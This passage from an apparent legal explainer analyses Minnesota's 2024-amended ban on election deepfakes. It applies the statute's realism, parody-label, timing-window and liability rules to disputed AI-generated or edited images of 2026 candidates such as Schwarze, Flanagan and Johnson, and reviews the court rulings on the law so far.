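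The picture's composition could decide this point. A single scene, with matching light and the two politicians looking at each other, suggests that they met. Attack ads often place cut-out portraits of two politicians side by side instead, and viewers don't infer a meeting because they understand that the designer put them there. FOX 9 described the picture only as an image of Schwarze "with" Haley, which could describe either layout.

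### Did the scene never happen?

The prosecution would also have to prove that the people depicted did not do what the picture shows. Schwarze and Haley could both testify about that, and if they had never met, their testimony would probably be enough.

If Schwarze and Haley had met, the answer would depend on how broadly a court described the conduct. Suppose Schwarze once posed with Haley at a fundraiser and the AI picture shows them together at a rally. The picture is not a deepfake if the conduct is "posing with Nikki Haley", because he did that, but it could be one if the conduct is "appearing with her at a rally". The statute refers only to "such speech or conduct", which gives little guidance. A sensible court would ask whether the invented details change what voters would conclude from the picture. Changing the wall behind a real handshake should not be a crime, but adding a podium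 with a "Haley for President" sign might be.

Schwarze's donation would not settle the matter for either side. In a defamation case, a statement is generally safe if its gist is true, even if some details are wrong, so a sender might argue that the picture showed a real political connection. Section 609.771 has no such rule. Giving money to a candidate is different from appearing with her, so a realistic picture of an appearance that never happened could be a deepfake even if it made a fair point about the donation.

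A recipient might also see at once that the image was artificial and still form the false impression that Schwarze and Haley were close allies. The definition does not cover that harm, because it depends on whether people believe the depicted conduct took place, not on what they infer about a friendship. Newspaper cartoonists rely on the same distinction when they draw two politicians in bed together. The broader definition that legislators considered and dropped in 2024 might not have covered it either, because it relied on comparing an altered item with its original, and an invented scene has no original.

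### Why AI is neither enough nor necessary

The "technical means" condition would be the easiest for a prosecutor to meet, because any AI-generated picture meets it. An ordinary photograph of two lookalikes probably would not, even if it fooled everyone. The condition was already in the bill, *H. F. No. 1370*, when it was introduced (Stephenson and Greenman, 2023).

Meeting this condition does not satisfy the realism test. AI can generate an obvious cartoon, so FOX 9's description of the picture as "AI-generated" does not establish that it was a deepfake. A composite made by hand could be a deepfake. A skilled designer who cut Schwarze out of one photograph, placed him beside Haley in another and matched the shadows might produce something more convincing than an AI image.

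One remark from the 2023 debates suggests that the law might not cover a simple photo composite. According to the complaint, Maye Quade told the Senate committee that misleadingly edited recordings were not deepfakes, partly because editing took only "a small editing tool on a computer" and not "substantial technical means". But under the statute, production must be "substantially dependent" on technical means, which need not be sophisticated, and a composite cannot be made without editing. Neu Brindley, whose amendment expressly mentioned pictures made with "photo editing software", would also hardly have needed to exempt them if everyone had agreed that the bill did not cover them.

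Maye Quade's other reason was sounder. She said that an edited speech still shows a person giving a speech they really gave. A composite that puts two people in a room they never shared shows an event that didn't happen.

### Does a parody label take a picture outside the law?

Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title of his Harris video, and the YouTube page carried a notice that sounds or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". In its February 2026 ruling on the request to block the ban, the Eighth Circuit held that he could not challenge the law because it did not apply to him. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the central passage: "Kohls's videos, labeled as parodies, are not deep fakes under the statute". The court reasoned that the label signaled to viewers not to take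 the statements as fact.

The same recording could be a deepfake without the label. Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying it was a parody, and Franson reposted his version. The Eighth Circuit said the law arguably covered her post, because a reasonable person could believe Harris had really spoken the words. So under the court's reading, whether something is a deepfake depends partly on how the sender presents it.

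The challengers unsuccessfully asked the full court to reconsider. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the panel had invented an exception, and repeated the argument that a label cannot change how realistic a recording is. It also objected that the panel took its test for parody from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a Supreme Court decision that interpreted the First Amendment, not a Minnesota criminal statute.

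The challengers have a point that "realistic" most naturally describes the item itself. But the definition requires the item to be so realistic that a reasonable person "would believe" something, and the word "parody" above a video changes what a reasonable person will believe. The court's reading gives effect to the "would believe" requirement. It also avoids the odd result that a sender could commit the crime while telling everyone that the item was fake.

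Even so, the ruling gives little practical guidance on how to label a picture. The law professor Eric Goldman raised this problem after the district court reached the same conclusion in 2025. His blog post *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law* noted that Kohls had used both a parody title and a notice about digital editing, and that the judge had not said whether one alone would have been enough. Goldman thought the ruling had in effect turned the ban into a labeling law, under which a sender could avoid trouble by writing "parody" on material that wasn't parody. He also doubted that anyone could predict what a judge would recognize as parody without a label. Provinzino had found the picture of Walz losing his arms an easy case, but Goldman asked, "Is that a parody? Or is it just stupid?"

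A future prosecutor might not accept the federal courts' reading. Minnesota's courts have the last word on what a Minnesota statute means, and a federal court's interpretation does not bind them. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal group that supported the petition, warned that state officials could interpret the law differently and that "the process is the punishment", since a defendant suffers through a case even if acquitted. However, the attorney general has argued that the law does not cover Kohls's labeled videos, which would make it awkward for the state to change its position.

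### Three versions of the picture

If the Schwarze picture was a cartoon, with exaggerated features or visible drawing, it was not a deepfake. It would not matter that a computer made it, that the two politicians had never met or that the sender wanted to hurt Schwarze. Pictures that fall between a cartoon and a photograph are harder to classify. Image generators can produce glossy, slightly exaggerated portraits that look like illustrations on a large screen and like retouched photographs on a small one. Even if two legislators who saw such a picture on a monitor called it a caricature, a delegate who glanced at it on a phone might have disagreed.

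A photorealistic, unlabeled picture of Schwarze and Haley greeting each other at a campaign event would probably meet the definition if no such meeting took place. A reasonable person would have no reason to doubt a realistic picture of an ordinary scene, a greeting is conduct, and software made the picture. The defense would be stronger if the picture only showed the two side by side, because it could then argue that the picture showed no conduct, or if they had greeted each other at a similar event.

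An AI label on that photorealistic picture would help the sender, but how much would depend on the label's wording and prominence. "This scene is fictional and was created with AI", in large type across the image, should take it outside the definition under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning. A faint "AI" in one corner might not, because many recipients would miss it on a phone. "Edited with AI" could also fail, because people use AI to brighten genuine photographs, and a reader might assume that this was one of them and the meeting was real.

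None of these labels contains the word "parody", on which the Eighth Circuit relied and which would be odd on an attack message that makes no joke. A court that followed the ruling's logic would ask whether the label made clear that the event never happened. The label would also have to stay with the picture. If a recipient cropped it out and forwarded the image, the new version could be a deepfake even though the original was not, much as Franson's repost of the Harris video lacked the protection of Kohls's title.

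## Was the message sent while the ban applied?

The Schwarze message almost certainly went out during the convention window, the 90 days before a political party nominating convention. This assumes that the Republicans' state convention counts as a "nominating convention", which a defense lawyer could dispute.

The Republican Party of Minnesota called its convention for 29 and 30 May 2026 in Duluth. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *2026 Minnesota Towns with March Elections Calendar* (2026) explains that when state election officials count backward from an event, they treat the day before it as the first day. By that method, the window opened on 28 February. FOX 9 published its story on 16 April, 43 days before the convention began.

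FOX 9 did not say when the message was sent. But the message would fall outside the window only if it went out nearly seven weeks before the story, and the station presented the complaints as current news.

The answer would have been different under an earlier version of the 2024 amendments. Maye Quade's Senate bill originally applied the ban only in the 30 days before a nominating convention, according to Stangl's (2024) legislative summary, *S.F. No. 3550*. Those 30 days would have started on 29 April, almost two weeks after FOX 9's report.

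### Do Minnesota's parties hold "nominating conventions"?

Minnesota's major parties endorse candidates at their conventions but nominate them in primaries. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *204B.03 Manner of Nomination*, major-party candidates for every partisan office except presidential elector "shall be nominated by primary". The Republicans' official notice likewise listed "Endorsing a Republican candidate for U.S. Senate" among the convention's purposes. Schwarze won that endorsement but never became the nominee.

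A defendant could therefore argue that Minnesota had no nominating convention in 2026, so the convention window never opened. This strict reading is not absurd, because the phrase would still have some use in presidential election years. State party conventions nominate presidential electors, who formally cast Minnesota's votes for president, and national conventions nominate the presidential candidates. The same sentence of the statute also mentions the "presidential nomination primary", and the legislature wrote it shortly after a fake Biden robocall had interfered with a presidential primary.

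Counting only national conventions, however, would produce a strange law. Section 609.771 protects candidates for offices from US senator down to school board member, and few people would make a deepfake of a would-be presidential elector. A deepfake of a Minnesota legislator could be illegal in the spring of a presidential year but legal in the spring of any other year, although the local campaign would be much the same. Legislators more likely used "nominating" loosely and meant the spring conventions where Minnesota's parties choose whom to support.

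The history of the 2024 amendments helps only a little. Both chambers' bills included nominating conventions from an early stage, but neither the enacted law nor the summary by Erickson and Stangl defines the term. At the 2023 hearing on the original ban, Torkelson described negative advertising that begins "once a candidate has been endorsed", according to the Minnesota House. His remark shows that legislators were thinking about endorsements when they discussed timing, but he made it a year before anyone proposed the convention window.

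FOX 9 treated the Republicans' May convention as the event that triggered the law. The legislators it interviewed excused the message because of the picture's style. If they had thought that endorsing conventions did not count, they could have given that simpler reason, but a short news story may not include everything they told the reporter.

No court, public official or legal scholar appears to have addressed the point, so both readings remain open. A Minnesota judge would have to weigh the window's purpose against the principle that a criminal law should make clear what it forbids. The broader reading is probably better, because it gives the window a function in every election year. But a defendant facing jail would have a serious argument for the narrower one, especially since Minnesota's election code uses "nominated" precisely.

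A convention vote may not be an "election", so a sender who wanted only to sway delegates could deny intending to "influence the result of an election". That defense would probably not help the sender of the Schwarze message, because intent to injure a candidate alone satisfies the law's intent requirement.

### Does any party's convention count?

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* refers to "a" political party nominating convention. It does not require the convention to be held by the depicted candidate's party or to have any role in that candidate's race. Read literally, the law allows a Republican convention to trigger the ban for deepfakes of DFL candidates, and for deepfakes of candidates for judge and school board, who run without party labels.

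This made little difference to the 2026 Senate race because the two major parties met on the same weekend. MPR News reported that DFL delegates gathered in Rochester while the Republicans were in Duluth. If the parties met several weeks apart, the literal reading would keep the ban in force for everyone until the later convention. A small party's late-summer convention could extend it further.

Local conventions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. State law requires each major party to hold a state convention at least once in every state general election year, according to GreenInfo's *Minnesota Statutes § 202A.12 State Convention, Authority of*. GreenInfo's *Minnesota Statutes § 202A.13 Committees, Conventions* adds that the parties must also provide for conventions in each congressional district and in many counties or legislative districts. If each of those counts, the ban starts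 much earlier. For example, a county convention on 1 March 2026 would have started the ban on 1 December 2025, before the February precinct caucuses, the neighborhood meetings that begin the process.

A court could avoid these results by requiring a connection between the convention and the candidate the deepfake was meant to injure or help. That would be sensible, but it would add a condition the legislature did not write. The Republican state convention counts under either reading, since its delegates were deciding whether to endorse Schwarze.

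### The ban's calendar for 2026

The absentee window is easier to date. It opens 46 days before an election, according to a flyer from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State. That is 26 June for the primary on 11 August and 18 September for the general election on 3 November. The office's *Elections Calendar* lists the same dates.

The table applies the ordinary reading to the US Senate race. It counts the state conventions as nominating conventions and leaves out local conventions and local elections.

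| Dates in 2026 | Did the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 February | No | More than 90 days before the state conventions |
| 28 February to 28 May | Yes | Convention window |
| 29 to 31 May | Unclear | Convention weekend |
| 1 to 25 June | No | Conventions over, absentee voting not yet open |
| 26 June to 11 August | Yes | Absentee window for the primary |
| 12 August to 17 September | No | Between the primary and the next absentee period |
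| 18 September to 3 November | Yes | Absentee window for the general election |
| 4 November to 31 December | No | After the general election |

By this count, the ban applied on 184 days of the year, about half. It had two gaps in the summer, so a person could lawfully have sent a deepfake of a Senate candidate on 20 June, broken the law by sending it on 30 June, and lawfully sent it again on 20 August.

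It is unclear whether the ban applied during the convention weekend, because it covers the days "before" a convention, which could mean before it opens or before the delegates finish voting. The state's counting method favors the first meaning, since it excludes the day of the event. The second fits the law's purpose better, because a fake that reaches delegates between ballots could do more damage than one they saw in March. But that may not be enough to convict someone when the text favors the first meaning.

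The statute also does not specify when the ban ends. It applies "after the start of the absentee voting period prior to" an election. A prosecutor who read this literally could argue that the ban began when absentee voting opened on 26 June and continued through the rest of the year. That reading would make the second absentee window pointless, so the ban almost certainly ends when the election is over.

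Local elections are a harder problem, because the absentee window also opens before a "regular or special state or local" election. Champlin, a Minneapolis suburb, was due to fill a council seat on 12 May 2026, according to Hennepin County's *Offices on the 2026 ballot* (2026). Absentee voting for an election on that date opens on 27 March. If any local election is enough, the Schwarze message fell within an absentee window as well as the convention window, and a prosecutor could rely on the absentee window if a judge rejected the broad reading of "nominating convention".

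This interpretation would make the ban apply for most of the year. Some towns hold elections in March, with absentee voting starting 30 days before, and Ballotpedia's *Minnesota state legislative special elections, 2026* lists two special elections for state House seats on 27 January. If absentee voting for those seats ran for the usual 46 days, the ban would have lapsed for only about 11 days between New Year's Day and the state conventions, from 28 January to 7 February. Legislators who specified a 90-day period before conventions are very unlikely to have meant a council race in Champlin to restrict what people across the state could send about a US Senate candidate. A court would probably limit the absentee window to the election that the sender was trying to influence, although here too the text doesn't specify this.

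### The ad attacking Peggy Flanagan

A dispute in the DFL's Senate primary, about seven weeks after the Schwarze story, shows how much can depend on timing. Lieutenant Governor Peggy Flanagan was running against US Representative Angie Craig. Craig had decided days before the DFL convention not to seek the endorsement there, hoping to win the primary instead, according to Lakeland News' *Adam Schwarze Wins Minnesota GOP Endorsement for U.S. Senate* (2026). The delegates endorsed Flanagan.

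That same weekend, a new television ad from North Star Dawn, a super PAC supporting Craig, accused Flanagan of raising money from corporate special interests. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. The ad showed Flanagan with her hand out in front of a pile of money, in what Audacy's *Lt. Gov. and US Senate candidate Peggy Flanagan criticizing attack ad* described as a manipulated photo.

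Flanagan objected that the group was "using an AI deepfake". Her campaign accused it of "misleading and manipulating voters", according to *The DFL backed Flanagan for Senate, but the money's on Craig*, a Star Tribune story syndicated in the Miami Herald. CBS News' *Peggy Flanagan slams ad for using "AI deepfake"* reported that Jerid Kurtz, the super PAC's spokesman, called her allegations baseless and said the group would "continue to follow every federal and state law". In the published part of his statement, Kurtz did not say whether the group had used AI or why it thought the ad was legal.

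Craig's campaign distanced her from the ad, saying that she did not support the use of AI in political ads and had co-sponsored legislation to prohibit deepfakes. But it also said that Flanagan's complaints were "meant to distract" from corporate money Flanagan had accepted as chair of the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, a national party group that was running ads on her behalf. Flanagan had distanced herself from those donations and told the association to return them, according to MPR News' *In heated Minnesota Senate primary, barrage of political ads is omen* (2026). Reinbold, one of Craig's constituents, called her response to the ad "tepid" in *Condemning Deepfakes in Political Ads* (2026) and published a letter he had sent her.

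Dozens of DFL legislators condemned AI deepfakes in political advertising, according to FOX 9's *New era of AI in political ads raises concerns over deepfakes*, which did not name or quote them. Flanagan's campaign told the station it was considering its legal options but gave no details. No report of a lawsuit or criminal charge over the ad has turned up.

The timing would have been a serious obstacle to any case. By 4 June, when the dispute was in the news, the conventions were over and absentee voting would not begin for another 22 days.

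Flanagan's lawyers might have gotten around the gap by pointing to the ad's first showings, which came over the convention weekend. Those showings might have been illegal if a station broadcast the ad before the DFL delegates had finished and if the window lasted until then. The available reports do not give the hour or even the exact day of the first broadcast. Showing that the super PAC bought the airtime earlier in May would not have helped, because although the law covers contracts to disseminate a deepfake, its time limits apply to the dissemination itself.

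The ad may also have kept running. In mid-July, well inside the absentee window, North Star Dawn was airing hundreds of commercials a week and had spent $9.4 million on the race, MPR News reported. One commercial accused Flanagan of hiding donations from special interests, much like the ad from the convention weekend. MPR News did not say whether any of the July ads contained the disputed image. If any did, the super PAC could not have relied on the June gap, because each broadcast would be a new act of dissemination.

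Even then, the image would have had to pass the realism test. Blois Olson, a political analyst who commented on the ad for two stations, said its makers had animated a photo from Flanagan's own campaign. He thought of a deepfake as something more like a cloned voice saying words she never said. The statute also covers pictures, and holding out a hand for money is more clearly "conduct" than standing beside Nikki Haley. But viewers have seen many attack ads that surround a politician with cash, and a reasonable person might understand the money as symbolic.

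Olson also told FOX 9 that he had seen the ad before he heard the accusation, and then had to watch it again. The fake may have been good enough to escape a professional's notice, which would help Flanagan. But Olson may just as easily have taken the scene for ordinary campaign exaggeration and never wondered whether it was real.

The Schwarze message probably arrived while the ban applied, but the legislators thought its picture was too cartoonish to count. The image in the Flanagan ad may have been more realistic, but most of the ad's known early broadcasts came when the ban did not apply. Flanagan beat Craig in the August primary, according to the Associated Press report in Ynet's *Another win for Democrats’ anti-Israel left as Peggy Flanagan takes Minnesota Senate* (2026).

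The June gap is hard to justify as policy. It leaves the early attacks that had worried Torkelson in 2023 outside the ban. Kurtz described such a plan from the attacker's side when he told the Star Tribune that Flanagan's allies had aimed their ads at delegates and that his group was "focused on talking to voters now". The current law covers the three months before an endorsement, then stops applying just as the primary campaign begins. The House's version of the 2024 bill would have avoided this. As the Minnesota House described it that February, the bill kept a 90-day period before primaries and added one before conventions.

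### Why "90 days before an election" is misleading

Much of the coverage of the Flanagan ad relied on a rule that the legislature had replaced two years earlier. Audacy, which owns the Minneapolis radio station WCCO, reported that Minnesota bans AI deepfakes in political ads "within 90 days of an election" and that the primary was 68 days away. *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake* (Selvig, 2026) repeated the rule and the day count for listeners of a station in Fargo, North Dakota. A reader of either story would reasonably conclude that the ad had run during the ban.

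FOX 9 also used the old rule in its June story, although in April it had correctly linked the ban to the Republican convention. CBS News listed both current windows accurately but did not work out whether the ad fell inside one.

The Minnesota Secretary of State's outdated 2024 guide may have contributed to the confusion, because it links to the 2023 edition of the statute, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023). A note at the top of that edition lists the 2024 amendments, but a reader who skips it will see only the superseded wording. A correct summary was available by June 2024, when the compliance firm State and Federal Communications described both new windows in *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024).

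The mistake matters because someone using the old rule would get the timing of both the Schwarze message and the Flanagan ad wrong. Under the 2023 rule, the ban in 2026 would have started on 13 May, 90 days before the primary. It would have run without a break until the general election on 3 November, because the 90 days before that election began on 5 August, before the primary. The Schwarze message would have been sent too early to be covered, while the Flanagan ad would have fallen within the period.

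A campaign misled by the old rule into sending a deepfake in the spring could still be prosecuted, because ignorance of the law is generally no defense to a criminal charge. The same campaign might also have withheld a lawful ad in early June or late August because it thought the ban was in force.

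## Who could be held responsible, and who can enforce the law?

If the Schwarze picture had been realistic enough to count as a deepfake, whoever ordered the message would have faced the greatest legal risk. Section 609.771 applies to anyone who knowingly or recklessly spreads a deepfake for a forbidden purpose, so it could also cover the company that sent the texts and a recipient who forwarded one. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and several officials and private people can ask a judge to stop a deepfake from spreading.

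Each person's guilt would depend mostly on what they knew and intended. Consent would rarely distinguish one person in this chain from another, because if neither Schwarze nor Haley agreed to the message, nobody who passed it along had their consent.

### The client and the consultant

A campaign or committee that commissioned the message would struggle to deny knowing that the picture was invented. It would also struggle to deny that it meant to injure the candidate, because the text criticized him weeks before a convention. In Minnesota statutes, "person" can generally include corporations and associations, so a prosecutor could charge the organization as well as the staff who approved the message.

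To convict a rival candidate, the prosecutor would have to prove that the candidate knew what the picture was and either took part in sending the message or intentionally helped. Benefiting from the message would not be enough. Outside groups often attack one candidate to help another without consulting either, so a motive would be poor evidence of involvement.

The law covers contracts to disseminate a deepfake, but it also requires the dissemination to take place during one of the two windows. A client who hired a texting company and canceled before anything went out has probably not committed the completed crime.

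The consultant's position is different because section 609.771 does not punish making a deepfake. But Minnesota's general law on accomplices, section 609.05, makes a person liable for a crime they intentionally help someone else commit. A consultant who made a realistic picture for this text, knowing that the client would send it unlabeled to delegates, could be guilty. Being paid is no defense, since someone can want both the fee and the result. A consultant who supplied a rough mock-up, or whose client removed a prominent label from the picture after delivery, could plausibly deny intending to help with a crime.

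### The texting vendor

Campaigns usually send mass texts through a commercial vendor. On many of these services, the client uploads a list of phone numbers, a message and a picture, and the software sends the texts automatically. A vendor whose employees never looked at the picture probably did not act recklessly. The case against the vendor would be much stronger if an employee had reviewed the picture and suspected it was fake, or if the company had kept sending it after Schwarze's lawyers complained.

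Intent is harder to assess. The statute requires that the dissemination "is made with the intent to injure a candidate or influence" an election, but does not specify whose intent counts. A prosecutor could argue that a vendor who knew about the fake is guilty because the client had the forbidden purpose. The vendor would answer that it only wanted to be paid and did not care who won. A court would probably require the vendor to share the client's purpose, or at least to intentionally help achieve it, because otherwise the law would punish a company for someone else's motive. Some vendors work for only one party and advertise their record of winning elections, which would make it harder to believe that they did not care who won. This leaves open whether federal law protects a vendor or an online platform.

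### People who forward or repost it

A delegate who forwarded the picture to turn others against Schwarze could be guilty if they knew it was fake, but not if they thought it was a real photograph. The delegate would not need any connection to the original sender. The law has no exception for ordinary voters or for people who share something without payment.

In the summer of 2024, former Republican state representative Jeremy Munson warned in Alpha News' *Be careful, Minnesota* that the Walz administration might charge a Republican candidate "for a re-tweet of a viral video". The law's text does permit prosecution for a repost. But Munson was worried about a goofy parody, and the courts have since said that a parody is not a deepfake if viewers can recognize it as a parody. The risk is greater when a convincing video has lost its label, as the Harris video had when Franson reposted Elon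 Musk's version. Reason reported that Franson and Kohls worried that their posts could violate the law. Their lawyers said the two hoped to keep sharing political memes, including some made partly with AI.

The law may also pose a problem for someone who reposts a deepfake to condemn it. The former senator and the Lakeville council member complained about the Schwarze message on social media, though FOX 9 did not report whether they included the picture. Suppose a Schwarze supporter posted the picture with the comment "Look how low they will go". The supporter knows it is fake, may not have asked either politician for permission, and may hope the post will win Schwarze votes, which is an intent to influence an election. Under a literal reading of the law, those facts come close to a crime, although the supporter is trying to undo the harm.

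This supporter would probably not be held responsible if the comment above the picture made clear that the scene never happened. Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning about Kohls's parody label, a reasonable person who read "this picture is fake" would not believe the scene was real. "Look how low they will go" is riskier, because readers could take it as criticism of Schwarze for meeting Haley. Schwarze could also give his supporters permission to repost the picture, though it is unclear whether they would need Haley's permission too.

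A news organization that shows a deepfake in a report about it has no specific exemption either, because the broadcaster exemption covers only candidates' own material. A reporter would normally avoid liability because the report is meant to inform viewers rather than change the election result, and because it identifies the item as fake.

### Which prosecutor would bring the case?

Section 609.771 does not name a prosecuting office, so Minnesota's general rules apply. Most first offenses under the section are misdemeanors. Under section 484.87, a city attorney normally prosecutes misdemeanors committed in the city, and the county attorney handles most of the rest. County attorneys also prosecute felonies, which under this law are repeat offenses. The attorney general has a limited role in criminal cases and usually becomes involved when a county attorney or the governor asks.

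Munson feared a politically directed prosecution. These rules make one less likely, because local prosecutors would ordinarily decide whether to file charges, and the governor's administration does not control them. But the rules also mean that nobody is clearly responsible for prosecuting a case about a message sent across the state. If a text reached delegates in 100 cities, prosecutors in many of them might be able to take the case, and each could reasonably leave it to someone else. A city attorney's office that mostly handles drunk driving and petty theft may also have little experience tracing the source of a political text.

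A victim cannot enforce the deepfake ban through the faster procedure Minnesota has for many other campaign complaints, in which administrative judges can review an accusation within days. That procedure covers chapters 211A and 211B of the statutes, which regulate campaign finance and campaign practices, but the legislature put the deepfake ban in the criminal code.

A criminal case is unlikely to help a candidate before the vote. Investigators have to identify the sender and gather evidence, and the prosecutor must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. Minnesota generally allows three years to charge an offense like this one, so a prosecutor could in principle file charges over the Schwarze message until spring 2029, long after the election it was meant to influence.

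### Asking a judge to stop it

The civil remedy is the part of the law that could work in time. The attorney general, any county or city attorney, a depicted person, or a candidate whom the deepfake has injured or is likely to injure can sue for an injunction, a court order to stop. Minnesota lets more people sue than some states do. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the Washington law firm Wiley, depicted candidates can sue in most states with such laws, but in a few, including Maryland, only the state can enforce them.

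Schwarze could have sued both as a depicted person and as an injured candidate. Haley was not running for anything in Minnesota, but she could have sued too, because the statute lets a depicted person sue without being a candidate or showing an injury. She might have objected because she did not want to appear to take sides in the race. A candidate who does not appear in the deepfake can also sue, but must show an actual or likely injury. If someone faked a video of Trump endorsing White, for example, Schwarze and Tafoya could both argue that it was likely to cost them support.

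The defendant must already be violating the law or be "reasonably believed to be about to violate" it. That wording suits an ad that runs every night better than a text message, because a vendor can send thousands of texts in an hour and no judge can remove them from people's phones. Once the sending stops, a plaintiff needs evidence that the sender plans to send more. The section does not provide for damages, so a candidate seeking money for harm already done would need a different claim, such as defamation.

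A plaintiff with a suitable case could first seek a temporary restraining order. A Minnesota judge can issue one before hearing from the other side if the harm is immediate and irreparable. A temporary injunction, which lasts longer, normally requires a hearing. The judge mainly considers who is likely to win, how much harm each side would suffer, and what the public interest requires.

In the Schwarze case, the judge would have wanted the complete message rather than a cropped screenshot, to see any label. Sworn statements from Schwarze and preferably Haley could have established that the scene never happened and that they had not consented. The judge would also have needed proof of the date and some evidence of what the sender knew. A letter telling the sender that the picture is fake helps show knowledge, because anyone who keeps sending it after a credible warning is at least taking a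 known risk.

Even with all this evidence, a judge might hesitate to block a political message shortly before a vote. The order would silence a speaker when the speech matters most, and an appeal may come too late to correct a mistake. But denying the order can harm the victim just as irreversibly.

### When nobody knows the sender

Both forms of enforcement are much harder when the sender is unknown. A Minnesota lawsuit ordinarily begins when the plaintiff serves a summons on the defendant, which the plaintiff can't do without knowing who the defendant is. To identify the sender, the plaintiff's lawyer could first ask the court for permission to demand records from the vendor or phone company. The sender could then hire a lawyer to fight the demand anonymously, citing the constitutional protection for anonymous political speech. That dispute could easily have outlasted the few weeks left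 before the convention.

The sender of a mass text usually leaves records. American mobile carriers require organizations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register first, and a texting vendor needs some way to bill its client. If the Schwarze message came through a commercial service, the service probably has a record of who paid for it. A vendor still sending the message could also be a defendant, so Schwarze might have been able to stop the texts before he learned who had ordered them.

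Police have stronger tools, including search warrants, but a judge will issue a warrant only if there is probable cause that someone committed a crime. Two legislators who had worked on the ban had publicly dismissed the picture as a caricature. Their opinion gave busy prosecutors an easy reason not to investigate, although it was not binding.

### No known enforcement

As of 5 December 2026, there was no known charge, conviction or injunction under section 609.771. A minor case, such as a misdemeanor charge in a city, could have gone unreported, but the press would almost certainly have covered an injunction against a well-known campaign. Flanagan threatened legal action over the super PAC ad in June, but no case was reported.

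By autumn, legal threats over AI ads were becoming more common elsewhere. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported on 2 October that candidates were turning to lawyers. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) described a dispute that had reached court. Also in October, a congressional race in southern Minnesota produced a much stronger case for an injunction than the Schwarze message.

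### The ad showing Jake Johnson with Tim Walz

In October, Rep. Brad Finstad, a Republican defending his seat in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District, ran a television ad that showed his DFL opponent, Jake Johnson, beside Governor Walz. Johnson's campaign called the image fake and talked of legal action, but the ad stayed on the air.

The campaign's website, Jake Johnson for Congress, cited the television stations KSTP and ABC 6 News as reporting that the image "never happened" and "raises questions about AI". It added that HuffPost had interviewed "the veteran and small business owner who was removed". This wording suggests that the image began as a real photograph of Johnson with someone else, whom an editor replaced with Walz. The campaign was summarizing coverage that helped it, and its summary does not establish whether anyone used AI. That would not matter under Minnesota law, because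 ordinary photo editing also counts as technical means.

Attack ads used this technique before modern image generators existed. In 2016, a Democratic ad in Florida included fake images of David Jolly, a Republican congressman, shaking hands with Trump, whom Jolly said he had never met. *Jolly, Trump Photos Are Fake*, a FactCheck.org article, reported that the images carried the word "dramatization" and that Jolly's lawyers had asked stations to stop showing the ad. In all three cases, the attacker paired a candidate with a politician whom the intended audience disliked. Haley was a liability for Schwarze among Republican delegates, and Walz was a natural choice for a Republican trying to make a Democrat unpopular in a conservative district.

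The Finstad ad would nevertheless have been easier to challenge than the Schwarze message.

| | Schwarze message | Finstad ad |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Unknown | Finstad |
| Form | Text message | Television ad, shown repeatedly |
| Appearance | A caricature, according to two legislators | Apparently an altered photograph |
| Evidence that the scene was invented | None published | An account from the person reportedly removed |
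| Timing | Convention window, if endorsing conventions count | Absentee window |

Johnson could have named a defendant immediately. The ad ran during the absentee voting period, so he would not have had to argue about the meaning of "nominating convention". His campaign had publicly called the image fake, which made it difficult for Finstad's campaign to claim later that it did not know. Because the ad was still running, an injunction could have prevented further broadcasts, although some people had already voted.

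Johnson's case would have been weakest at the same point as Schwarze's, because standing beside another politician may not count as "conduct". A defendant might argue this point as Schreiber did in a Montana dispute. *Schreiber HD 76 Response* (Schreiber, 2026) answered a complaint about a video that combined images of Barack Obama and a state politician, John Fitzpatrick. It said the ad did not show the men meeting or interacting and only put separate images in one frame to make a rhetorical point. That is a good defense of an obvious collage, but it would be less persuasive for Finstad if an editor had replaced a real person in a real photograph, because the result would look like a meeting. If Johnson and Walz had posed together on another occasion, however, Finstad could argue that the image showed nothing false about Johnson's conduct.

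Johnson had little leverage over the television stations, which generally have to carry a candidate's own ads and are exempt from the ban when they do. Jolly's lawyers had more in 2016 because the ad in that case came from the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, and stations may refuse ads from party committees. Johnson would have needed an order against Finstad's campaign itself.

Walz, as a depicted person, could have asked for the same order. So could Attorney General Keith Ellison or a local prosecutor. But Ellison and Walz both belong to the DFL, so a suit by either against a Republican congressman in the last weeks of a campaign would have looked partisan, whatever its merits.

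By 23 October the argument over advertising had widened, and claims from both campaigns were drawing pushback (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota 1st congressional district race*). Johnson's campaign issued press releases on everything from union endorsements to individual town halls, but none from October through Election Day announced a lawsuit over the image. A campaign that publicized so much would probably have announced a suit against its opponent, but the lack of an announcement does not prove that nobody filed one.

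Johnson's campaign may have decided that a lawsuit was not worth the trouble. It had already obtained news coverage that called the image into question, at no cost and without proving Finstad's intent. If a judge had refused to stop the ad, Finstad could have presented the ruling as a vindication just before the vote. By the campaign's own account the race was very close, with one poll putting Johnson ahead 47 to 46, so it also had strong reasons to spend its remaining time and money on voters.

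## What have courts decided about Minnesota's law?

Section 609.771 was enforceable when the Schwarze message went out, because federal courts had refused to block it. No court is known to have decided whether the law is constitutional. Kohls and Franson challenged it in one lawsuit, and X Corp., the company behind Elon Musk's social network, challenged it in another. So far, judges have ruled on who was entitled to sue and on whether Franson waited too long to ask for emergency relief.

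Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the law had "thus far survived" X's challenge, which is true only in the sense that the law stayed in force.

### The mock Harris ad in court

Kohls posted his labeled Harris video on YouTube on 26 July 2024, and Franson reposted Musk's unlabeled version the next day. On 27 September, Kohls and Franson sued Attorney General Ellison and Chad Larson, the county attorney where Franson lives. They claimed the law violated the First Amendment and was too vague.

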